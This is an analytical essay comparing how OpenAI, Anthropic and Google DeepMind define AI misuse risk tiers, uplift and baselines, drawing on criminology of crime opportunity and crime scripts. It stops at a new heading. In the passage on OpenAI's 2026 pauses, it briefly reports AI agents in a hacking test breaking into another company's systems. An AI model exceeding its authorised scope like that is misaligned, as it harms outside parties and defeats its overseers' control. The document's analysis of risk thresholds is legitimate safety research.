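# AI uplift and attack routes: strengthening old ones, opening new ones

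## Background: AI misuse, uplift and the criminology of opportunity

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as defrauding people, breaking into computer networks or, in the most serious cases, making a biological or chemical weapon. The companies that build the most capable systems test them for such uses and repeatedly face the same question. If AI helps an attacker, does it matter whether the attack was already possible?

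When an attack has happened before, defenders know roughly what it looks like and analysts can count how often it succeeds, but there is no such record for an attack that nobody could carry out until now. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the AI abilities the company treats as dangerous, builds on this difference. It sets a High threshold for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm and a Critical threshold for models that create unprecedented ways to cause harm. Some criminologists make a similar distinction. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes AI in criminal hands as amplifying existing threats and generating new risks.

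The description "already possible" is incomplete without stating who could carry out the attack and with what means. A government laboratory may be able to do something that nobody else can. Other attacks are possible in theory but so laborious that nobody has bothered to carry them out. A route is the sequence of steps by which a given kind of actor reaches a given harm. Whether AI strengthens a known route in such cases or opens a new one depends on who is attacking and what they had to work with before.

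### Models, safeguards and software flaws

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most people use these models as chatbots, but they can also write and run software, search the web and operate other tools. Developers usually keep their best models on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which gives the developers some control over how the models are used. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, check who holds an account, or limit access to customers they trust. Measures like these, which keep people from using a model for harm, are called safeguards.

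According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), developers now combine several safeguards, from training through to monitoring after release, so that a single failure does less damage. Sophisticated attackers still got past the safeguards about half the time in tests that allowed ten attempts.

A developer loses most of this control when it releases an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it behaves. Once the developer publishes them, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use. This makes misuse harder to prevent and trace, as IISD, a sustainable development institute, notes in its summary of the 2026 edition of the safety report. In late 2025 the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If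 that gap persists, an ability that one company withholds today will probably be free to download before long.

Another recurring term in this debate is "zero-day", which in computer security means a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to prepare. An attacker with one can get into a system even if its owner has installed every available update. OpenAI regards attacks that use new zero-days or other new methods as generally the most serious kind, because they are scarce and hard to predict.

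### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is what a person can do with an AI model beyond what they could do without it. The baseline for this comparison is the tools and knowledge the person would have had anyway.

A fraudster may want to write to a bank's customers in a language he barely speaks. If he has no internet and his alternative to an AI model is a dictionary, the model gives him enormous uplift. If he has a search engine and a free translation site, he could write a passable letter in an afternoon without the model, so it saves him the afternoon and removes a few odd phrases that might have given him away. If his alternative is last year's model, this year's adds almost nothing.

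Now keep the search engine as the baseline and change the person. An experienced swindler who grew up speaking the language gains little on any single letter. A state intelligence service has native speakers on its payroll and gains nothing in quality, though it may gain a great deal in volume if it can suddenly send a different letter to every customer. The model is the same in every case. (The example is not far-fetched. Tong (2025), in *The New Actor*, relays an FBI finding that AI translation has reduced the errors in grammar and spelling that used to mark foreign fraudsters who target Americans.)

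A claim about uplift therefore means little without a stated baseline and user. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry defines the user as a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline as unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. For AI research, OpenAI instead uses the productivity of its own researchers in 2024 as the baseline.

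Measuring uplift from a fixed date shows how small gains accumulate. If a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, every gain can look small even as the total over five years grows large. Comparing each model with a 2021 baseline shows that total. But a 2021 baseline does not describe the choice a developer faces now. Withholding a model deprives an attacker only of the difference between that model and the best alternative available today, which may well be a free open-weight model. The 2021 baseline is therefore suited to measuring how much AI as a whole has added to the danger, and a present-day baseline to measuring how much one more model adds. People who disagree about uplift can both be right if they are using different baselines without saying so.

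They may also be using "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects some of the competing usages. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI Safety Institute reserves the word for help to bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it similarly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not define how to measure it. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

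The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a large one, designed to measure what an unreleased frontier model added to ordinary internet access. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, registered over 2,000 and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", the usual name for people who play the attacker in a test. All were non-experts, and the organisers tried to spread prior experience with language models evenly over three experimental conditions.

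What counts as ordinary internet access keeps changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now have built-in AI, and that people in the group without AI may quietly use a commercial chatbot after hours. If the chatbot helps them, the gap between the groups narrows and the trial understates what AI contributes. A trial with novices also supports conclusions only about novices. *Principles and Guidelines* rightly recommends reading any single study as evidence about one combination of people, task, setting and model.

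Risk modellers make the same subtraction, using the expected harm from attacks instead of test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with baseline risk, the risk when no language models are in use, estimated from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment. The risk that language models add to this baseline is called marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to five classes of attacker, from OC1, whose scenario is phishing (tricking people with fake messages), to OC5, whose scenario is espionage against targets of interest to states.

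This procedure works well for ransomware, which has a long history to draw on, but badly for risks that have none. *A Methodology* acknowledges this for one case, the loss of human control over an AI system, where there is no baseline to estimate. An attack that only AI makes possible seems to raise the same difficulty, because its baseline risk is zero by definition and past frequencies can't show how far above zero it will rise.

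### Offenders and their opportunities

Trials and models of this sort concern what people could do with AI, not what they would do. Criminologists have studied whether people act on opportunities for crime for several decades.

For much of the field's history, criminologists mainly studied why some people become offenders. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, objects that this confuses explaining the criminal with explaining the crime. Even someone strongly inclined to steal needs an opportunity, meaning a situation that makes the offence possible, easy, safe or rewarding.

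The best-known form of the idea is Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's routine activity theory, published in 1979. It holds that a predatory crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet in the absence of a capable guardian. The guardian is seldom a police officer and can simply be a neighbour who happens to be at home. Crime can therefore rise even when the number of would-be criminals does not. Cohen and Felson used this to explain the growth of burglary in the United States between 1960 and 1970. More homes stood empty during the day, because more women had jobs and more people lived alone, and television sets had become easier to carry. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) even call the weight of the smallest television on sale the best predictor of a year's burglary rate.

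Clarke proposes another element, the crime facilitator, which is a tool essential to a particular kind of offence, such as a car, a credit card or a gun. An AI model used by an attacker fits most naturally in this category, though AI models could also affect the other elements, for instance by helping defenders guard a network.

Routine activity theory takes the offender's motive for granted, while the rational choice view deals with how the offender decides. *Modeling Offenders' Decisions* (Clarke and Cornish, 1985) developed this view as a framework for research and policy. Offenders want something, such as money, status, sex or excitement, and they choose a way of getting it that seems worth the effort and risk. They decide hastily and with poor information, and they give more weight to the chance of being caught on the spot than to the sentence a court might impose later.

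Offenders' choices are also very specific. Felson and Clarke point out that a joyrider looks for a car with good acceleration, a thief who sells parts may prefer an older model, and someone who just wants to get home takes whichever car is easiest. A measure that stops one may not hinder the others. By the same reasoning, "cyberattack" is too broad to be a very useful category, since it covers both a gang that wants ransom money and an intelligence service that wants to stay unnoticed for years.

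Tong concludes that AI-enabled crime still fits existing criminological frameworks, because it starts with a human intention and a human collects the proceeds. Campedelli has more doubts, but they concern autonomous AI agents that interact with one another. The older theories still seem adequate for crimes in which people use AI as a tool.

A more awkward problem is that much of the evidence comes from burglars, shoplifters and robbers, and a person who wants to kill thousands may not weigh effort and risk as they do. Clarke answers that even determined offenders take some account of difficulty. His best example is aircraft hijackings, which fell from about 70 a year to about 15 after airports began screening passengers and baggage in the early 1970s. That is encouraging, but hijackers were a mixed group, and so few people have attempted the gravest biological or chemical attacks that there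 is little evidence to test the theory against.

### Safeguards as situational prevention

Situational crime prevention applies these theories by changing the settings in which crimes happen rather than the people who commit them. The approach grew out of work at the British Home Office in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers found that whether a boy absconded from a training school seemed to depend more on how the school was run than on his personality or background. This suggested that redesigning the school could reduce absconding. Clarke sorts the resulting measures by whether they make a crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or more difficult to excuse. Standard examples include steering locks on cars, baggage screening and caller identification on telephones.

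A safeguard on an AI model is a situational measure in this sense. Refusals and filters add effort, and account checks and monitoring add some risk of exposure, but none of them makes anyone less inclined to attack. The closest category in Clarke's classification is "controlling facilitators", which also covers the use of plastic beer mugs in pubs because they make poor weapons.

The approach has faced the same objection from the beginning. Clarke (1980) reports in *Situational crime prevention* that critics thought physical barriers merely suppress an impulse that will come out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. This is called displacement, where offenders who are blocked move to another place, time, target, method or offence. Conversely, a measure can reduce offences beyond the places, targets or methods it protects, which Clarke and Weisburd called diffusion of benefits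 in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*.

Looking back in 2012, Clarke explained that if opportunity only determines when and where a crime occurs, removing an opportunity moves the crime elsewhere, but if opportunity is a cause of crime, removing it should reduce crime overall. Researchers have since measured displacement in many settings and mostly found it partial, but the rational choice view already implies that it should vary from case to case. Clarke and Weisburd argue that it depends on whether another crime offers roughly the same benefit without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. The POP Center's *Step 12* applies this by advising police to look for the easiest change open to the offender, because that is the one he is most likely to make.

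The rule applies easily to AI. When a model refuses the fraudster's request for a letter, he can reword the request, try another company's model, download an open-weight one, pay a translator or give up. If a free model writes nearly as good a letter, the refusal has delayed him by perhaps an hour. If he has no substitute, meaning no other tool or route that would work nearly as well for similar money and effort, the refusal may have ended the attempt.

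Attackers blocked by a model's safeguard fall back on other tools, which are also the baseline for measuring the model's uplift today. If an attacker is determined and knows the alternatives, the safeguard can prevent no more harm than the model would have added to those tools. Many attackers are less determined and less well informed, and refusing them may prevent more harm than the comparison of tools suggests.

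## The two tiers as AI companies define them

OpenAI's rules for when to release a model and when to stop developing one distinguish between strengthening known attack routes and opening new ones. Its public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The framework itself uses slightly different wording, defining High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors" and Critical ones as those that present a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent".

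"Pathway" and "vector" both roughly mean a route, but the rest of the wording differs in meaning. "Significantly" sets a minimum size for High, whereas almost any help could be said to amplify an existing pathway. Under "meaningful risk", OpenAI can rate a model Critical before anyone has shown that the new route works. "No ready precedent" is a weaker condition than "unprecedented", because an attack that a state laboratory attempted in secret decades ago has a precedent, but hardly a ready one.

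OpenAI's High and Critical tiers share the same threshold for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that helps a fraudster write letters to bank customers therefore reaches neither tier, however much it helps.

### The thresholds for each kind of risk

OpenAI applies the two tiers to three "Tracked Categories", and the thresholds it sets there are much more specific than the general definitions.

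In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did, enough to enable them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI expects such a model to make terror attacks by non-state actors more likely and more frequent. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considers most dangerous. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention.

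Between High and the first Critical condition, the user changes from a novice to an expert, the weapon changes from known to novel, and the feared death toll rises to millions. Because these all change together, a model that greatly helped experts make known weapons, but was too terse or technical for novices, would meet neither threshold as written.

The second Critical condition covers regulated agents, which governments by definition already know about. A model can therefore reach the tier for new routes with an old weapon, provided that no human has to do the work. OpenAI also uses "vector" in two senses. In the general definition it means a way of causing harm, but in the biology threshold the example of a novel vector is an agent, the weapon itself. The two senses need to be kept separate because a new weapon could be made with ordinary laboratory steps, and a known weapon could be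 made by a process that nobody has run before.

The cybersecurity thresholds are closer to a single scale. A High model removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-defended) targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

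Both tiers include finding and exploiting flaws. In the Critical tier, the model does this to more systems, and better-defended ones, with less human guidance. Attackers were using zero-days long before language models existed, so this condition does not describe a new kind of attack, although the number of systems one person can attack could be new. That number is what worries OpenAI, which says that if a model could exploit all software, a single actor might cause a catastrophe by attacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. Only the condition about novel strategies depends on the attack being new in the ordinary sense.

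AI self-improvement, the third category, involves no attacker. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is making the step from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The two tiers differ in how much a model speeds up research. OpenAI says it chose the High threshold partly because the large investments in safety and security that Critical self-improvement will demand must be well under way by the time a model reaches High.

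*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, points out that the High threshold for biology does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that could mean a hundred potential weapon-makers or a million. The critique also calls the High threshold for cyber vague, and objects that AI may enormously strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. Both objections are fair, but they concern where the thresholds are set, and stating a percentage would answer the first.

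OpenAI restated the thresholds in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical wording for weapons and cyberattacks almost exactly, but OpenAI adds examples. One example of a Tier 2 cyber capability is "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws, so novelty appears in the tier meant to cover the scaling of existing attacks. The framework also sets a far lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

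### What each tier triggers

A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. High capability in biology and chemistry requires security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. High capability in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls.

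A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because it could still do damage if someone stole or misused it or if it acted against its developers' wishes. A stricter rule in all three categories requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025 it had specified none, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

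OpenAI does not seem to have replaced its Preparedness Framework by November 2026. When it published its legal framework in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework and needed a broader approach. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) applied the two Critical cyber conditions of April 2025 to Astra, the first model rated Critical. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 17 November, still groups its evaluations under High and Critical.

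The halt was partial. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The Critical rating was not the only reason for the pauses, because OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into another company's systems. On 1 September OpenAI said that safeguards for such a model must prevent attackers from using it against hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. It judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

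Those two aims may not amount to the "Critical standard" that the halt rule requires, because they describe what should not happen without specifying how sure OpenAI must be that it won't. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same complaint about the High standard, arguing that "sufficiently minimize" could apply equally well to any level of danger.

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI thus compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide how dangerous it is, and with other companies' current models to help decide how much protection it needs.

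### "Net new" risks in both tiers

A risk can enter either tier only if it first qualifies for tracking. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The "net new" criterion complicates the division between the tiers. A risk is net new if the outcome cannot be realised as described, including its scale, actor and cost, with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI.

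So every risk in the High tier must be new in some sense, although OpenAI defines that tier by its effect on existing vectors. If a novice becomes able to make a known biological weapon that only experts could make before, the outcome is net new because of the actor. In cybersecurity, the outcome can be net new because of scale, as when a group that could attack ten companies a month becomes able to attack ten thousand.

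The two ideas are compatible if "net new" refers to outcomes and the tiers refer to means. Then High covers new outcomes that attackers reach by old means, and Critical covers new means. This is probably the most charitable interpretation. It fits the novice and the busy hackers well but the Critical thresholds less well, because those thresholds include a known biological agent made without human help and a kind of cyberattack that people have carried out for years.

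OpenAI does not follow that reading consistently either. In a footnote it contrasts "existing risks", which past deployments can teach it about, with "net-new risks", which may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened. If all tracked risks were net new, none of them would be existing risks. OpenAI also calls the danger from self-improvement net new while giving it a High tier.

Whether an outcome counts as net new depends on how narrowly it is described. A model that helps novices only makes "a biological attack" more likely, but it makes "a biological attack by someone with an undergraduate degree and a small budget" possible for the first time. Read literally, the cost clause makes an attack net new even if a model only cuts its cost from $100,000 to $80,000, because nobody could carry it out for $80,000 before. OpenAI presumably does not intend that, but the text gives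 no minimum change in scale, actor or cost.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separate thresholds named for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons production. It has no such pair for cyberattacks.

A model reaches Anthropic's non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This is close to OpenAI's High threshold, but Anthropic counts deploying the weapon as well as creating it, and gives no baseline year.

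Anthropic has changed how it defines the upper threshold. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, a definition based on who was using the model. Its February 2026 version set the threshold at significant help to attackers (for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing) with weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. That definition was based on the severity of the damage and the team's resources, and nothing in it apart from the heading required the weapon to be novel.

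Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). A model now reaches the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The model must let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes take a weapon from design to deployment without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic also lowered the required harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

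In a footnote, Anthropic sets the baseline for this comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because, if the comparison were with the present, the threshold would stop applying just as the danger became widespread. Once one widely available model could replace the specialist, no team would need to recruit him, so no later model could be credited with replacing him.

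The new wording is easier to examine than the old one because evaluators can ask which of the specialist's tasks a model can do. But it also brings Anthropic's upper threshold closer in structure to OpenAI's High threshold. A team that hires the specialist could already attempt the weapon. Even if the weapon is novel, the model's contribution is to make a rare skill common, so that more teams can attempt the weapon without the specialist. This removes a bottleneck for a particular class of attacker.

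Anthropic also differs from OpenAI in what it does when a model reaches each threshold. At the non-novel threshold, it plans to maintain its existing protections, including filters, access controls and tests by outside attackers. At the novel threshold, it plans protections at least as strong for a wider set of uses, and it will advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Neither threshold triggers an automatic halt. Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get reliable help or steal the model, but it declines to commit to meeting it on its own.

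Anthropic itself expressed doubts about neat tiers when it explained a change to its policy in March 2025, writing that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

### Google DeepMind and expected harm

Google DeepMind began with a division much like OpenAI's. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had one biological threshold for helping non-experts develop known threats and another for helping experts develop novel ones. By the third version, from September 2025, a single threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model likewise reaches the cyber threshold if its help with high-impact attacks would add severe harm.

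Under this approach, a known weapon and a novel one count equally if they add the same expected harm, so nobody has to decide whether a weapon is known or novel. Instead, the difficulty is in estimating the expected harm of a new kind of attack, because that depends on how probable the attack is, and there are no past frequencies to base the probability on.

### Two earlier divisions

Before the companies wrote their thresholds, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2018) had distinguished three ways that AI changes threats. Existing threats expand when AI takes over work that used to need human labour or expertise, so that more people can attack more targets more often. New threats arise when AI completes tasks that would be impractical for humans, or when attackers exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use. The typical attack also changes,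 becoming more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

This scheme has two features that OpenAI's lacks. "Impractical" is weaker than "unprecedented", so it covers attacks that people could carry out in principle but never would because of the labour. The scheme also treats a change in character as a separate category. If most fraudulent messages used to be crude and most are now tailored to the recipient, defenders who look for crude messages will miss most of them, even if no single message is of a new type. A two-tier scheme would have to count this as amplification, although "more of the same" describes it poorly.

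Jonas Sandbrink's division, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), concerns only biology. He argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly lower barriers by helping more people do what experts already can. Biological design tools, specialised AI systems for designing molecules and organisms, mainly raise the ceiling of harm, because they could help sophisticated actors make something worse than anything known. He also expected language models to make the design tools easier to use, which might give one group both kinds of help.

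The ceiling measures severity. It can rise without a new route, for instance if an attacker follows familiar steps with a more dangerous agent, and a new route may not raise it. OpenAI's legal framework uses terms close to Sandbrink's, defining weapons and cyber risks as those that arise from "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or from increasing the potential impact of an attack. It does not assign lower barriers to Tier 2 and greater impact to Tier 3.

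The table compares what the schemes say they separate with the features that actually decide where a capability falls.

| Scheme | Stated division | What it really sorts by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Existing and new vectors | Skill of user, novelty and severity of weapon; autonomy of model in one Critical condition |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Existing and new vectors | Autonomy of model, scale, and strength of the target's defences; novelty of strategy in one Critical condition |
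| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Existing and new vectors | Speed and autonomy of AI research |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Non-novel and novel weapons | Skill and resources of user, severity of harm |
| Anthropic, since May 2026 | Non-novel and novel weapons | Skill of user at the lower threshold; scarcity of the expertise replaced, and novelty of weapon, at the upper |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One threshold per misuse risk | Added expected harm; resources of user for weapons |
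| Brundage and colleagues | Expanded threats, new threats, altered character | Scale and access, practicality for humans, typical form of attack |
| Sandbrink | Lower barriers, higher ceiling | Number of capable users, severity of the worst outcome |

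## What a route to harm is, and how help with one step changes it

Deciding whether AI strengthens a known route or opens a new one requires a way to tell routes apart. OpenAI gives no rule for this. Criminologists faced the same problem with ordinary crimes, and they usually start by breaking an offence into steps.

### Crime scripts and attack chains

In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Derek Cornish took the idea of a script from cognitive scientists, who used it to explain how people make sense of events. Their favourite example was a restaurant. Anyone who has eaten in one knows to enter, wait for a table, read the menu, order, eat, pay and leave, and so can follow a story that mentions only the order and the bill. Cornish proposed describing crimes the same way, as a series of scenes in which earlier ones make later ones possible.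 Each scene needs a cast, props and a location.

A subway robber, for example, often prepares elsewhere. He then enters the station, waits for the right conditions or creates them, takes the property and gets away. Cornish recommended starting from a general list of scenes like this one, because offenders leave things out when they describe their crimes and the list shows where the gaps are. Police knowledge has gaps too. Detectives who want to identify stolen cars may learn a lot about how thieves disguise them but much less about how thieves got them.

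Scripts are useful for crime prevention because every scene is a place to intervene. An offender has to get through all of them, so stopping him at one is enough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing publishes a version of Cornish's script for stealing a car from a car park, with countermeasures beside each step. Alarms and immobilisers hinder the theft, attendants and exit barriers make it harder to drive out, and surveillance of dumping sites covers the aftermath.

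*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), describes a script for cyberattacks, the seven-stage attack chain developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin. Attackers study a target, prepare a tool, deliver it, exploit a flaw to run it, install something that keeps them inside, control it from a distance, and finally do what they came for, such as copying files. The paper combines this chain with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the many techniques real attackers have used to carry out such steps. ATT&CK sorts these techniques under 14 broader "tactics", such as gaining initial access.

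### When two routes are the same

When each step of a crime can be done in several ways, there are many routes to the same outcome. Cornish's example is "ringing", in which professionals steal cars and disguise them for resale. It has at least five steps: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. With only two ways of doing each step, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible routes. Most may never work well, and a few proven ones become routine. Others may appear when the police block the usual ones.

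Whether these are 32 routes or one route with 32 variants depends largely on the level of description. Cornish admits that it is difficult to decide when scripts are similar enough to group together, "or when it is useful to do so". A subway mugging is a kind of robbery from the person, which is a kind of robbery, which is a kind of theft. Almost nothing is new when described only as theft, but every incident is new if the description includes details such as which platform the robber stood on.

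The same freedom exists with AI. Suppose twenty specialists in a state's intelligence service once spent a year and $5 million breaking into an electricity company and cutting off a city's power. Now a lone amateur with an AI model does the same in a month for $5,000. Whether he has followed a known route depends on which features of the two attacks have to match.

| What has to match | The state team and the amateur | Is it the same route? |
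|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A city loses power both times | Yes |
| Method | The model may repeat the team's steps or find others | Only if it repeats them |
| Target | The same company | Yes |
| Actor | Twenty specialists, one amateur | No |
| Cost | $5 million, $5,000 | No |
| Scale | One city each | Yes, until other amateurs join in |

Several of these answers hold only under certain conditions. The target is the same only if the amateur wants what the state wanted. A state picks an electricity company for strategic reasons, but an amateur might prefer a former employer, or a hospital that no government had a reason to attack. The scale is the same only while he is the only amateur attacking. If fifty others follow him within a year, the electricity companies may run out of repair crews, and the blackouts could last far longer than any the state team caused.

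The method again raises Cornish's problem of telling a new route from a variant of an old one. If the model does exactly what the specialists did, the script is the same, with the model in their place. If it gets in through a flaw that no specialist would have had time to look for, one of the seven scenes is different. Some people would call that a new route and others a variant, and no fact about the attack determines which is right.

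If a route is defined partly by who can follow it, an amateur who becomes able to do what once took a state has opened a new one. OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which mentions actor and cost, leads to the same conclusion. But that conclusion depends on comparing the state directly with the amateur, and the change from one to the other can be gradual. Suppose one model lets ten specialists do the work of twenty, the next lets three do it, and later models let a single expert, then a good graduate, and finally an amateur do it. Nobody would call any one of these improvements a new route, yet together they let an amateur do what once took a state.

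Cornish suggests grouping crimes by whatever matters for preventing them, which may include their goals, targets, locations, risks and required skills. That seems right for AI too, but it means different people should group attacks differently. An engineer at the electricity company cares mostly about method, because the same software repairs keep out both spies and amateurs. A security service that watches a few dozen foreign hacking units cares about the actor, because it can't watch or threaten someone it has never heard of. An insurer cares about scale. All three can disagree about whether the same blackout was new without any of them being wrong.

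A new route can also consist entirely of old steps. Cornish mentions "phone phreakers", who had learned to use the telephone system secretly and without paying. In the 1980s some of them moved on to computer hacking, where this skill helped them explore networks at home and abroad. Free calls and remote computers both existed already, and the opportunity came from combining them. So finding a precedent for every step of an AI-assisted attack doesn't show that the whole attack has one.

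### The argument over whether cybercrime was new

Around the turn of the century, criminologists disagreed in much the same way about the internet. In *Virtual Criminality*, Peter Grabosky (2001) argued that online crime was largely "old wine in new bottles". He considered it "basically the same as the terrestrial crime with which we are familiar", with much of it differing only in the medium.

Grabosky's argument, which Miguel Cano Paños translated into Spanish as *Criminalidad virtual* (2019), starts from motives. Computer criminals want money, sex, power, revenge or adventure, as criminals always have, and the thrill of deception was behind the original Trojan Horse as much as the malicious programs named after it. But Grabosky acknowledged that technology gave people an unprecedented ability to act on these motives. He also saw that distance would make policing harder. If he were in Australia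 and fell for an investment fraud run from Albania, the authorities in both countries might have higher priorities.

Other criminologists put more weight on the setting. David Wall argued in 1998 that the internet was so novel that "new wine, but no bottles!" described it better, as *Reconsidering Crime and Technology* (Lusthaus, 2024) recounts. Wall and Grabosky agreed about many of the facts, but Grabosky held the motive and the type of offence fixed, while Wall looked at the environment in which offenders acted.

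In a 2005 article, which Wall later reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), Majid Yar tested Grabosky's claim that routine activity theory explains online crime as well as it explains burglary. The theory holds that crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no guardian is present. Yar found that these core concepts carry over to a significant degree. But the theory requires offender and target to meet at a particular place and time, while on the internet almost everybody is within instant reach of everybody else. One person with few resources can also affect thousands of others at once. Yar concluded that these differences gave "qualified support" to the idea that cybercrime is a new and distinctive form of crime.

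On this approach, an offence is new to the extent that older explanations of it stop working, even if people could have committed it before. This standard is useful for AI because defenders have long relied on highly skilled attackers being scarce. If AI ends that scarcity, their plans may fail even against attacks whose steps are all already documented.

*What are Cybercrimes?* (Wall, winter 2004/05) proposes classifying offences by what would happen to them if the internet disappeared. Some would continue because offenders would turn to other means of communication, and Wall regards these as traditional crimes that happen to involve a computer. "Hybrid" cybercrimes, such as global frauds, would also continue, but they would become less common and reach fewer countries. "True" cybercrimes, among which he counts spam and phishing, would vanish. The distinction matters in practice because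 existing laws and police experience usually cover the traditional and hybrid offences but may not cover the true ones.

A similar division became standard with a 2013 report for the British Home Office. The report calls crimes "cyber-dependent" if people can commit them only with a computer or network, and "cyber-enabled" if they are older crimes that computers let people commit on a larger scale.

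Lusthaus thinks this division may be illusory in practice. The European Commission, for example, lists phishing both as a crime specific to the internet and as a form of fraud. Scammers can also trick people out of their bank details by letter or telephone, and Lusthaus traces one kind of email scam from Nigeria directly back to campaigns on paper. Even the gangs behind banking malware, which seems more purely digital, need people to get it onto victims' machines and "money mules" to move the proceeds through bank accounts. A crime script for the whole operation has one or two digital scenes in the middle of an otherwise conventional theft.

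The classification has also hindered the policing of online fraud, which was more common than cyber-dependent crime all along. Lusthaus reports that in some jurisdictions, police cybercrime units take the cyber-dependent cases and leave online fraud to conventional fraud teams, which often avoid investigations that involve computers.

Lusthaus's evidence, however, concerns crime for profit. A profitable attack has to end with somebody getting money, so it always involves theft, fraud or extortion. An attack meant to black out a city doesn't need any of these. His case that what seems new is mostly old is therefore stronger for ordinary cybercrime than for the catastrophes that OpenAI's tiers are about.

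### Taking AI away

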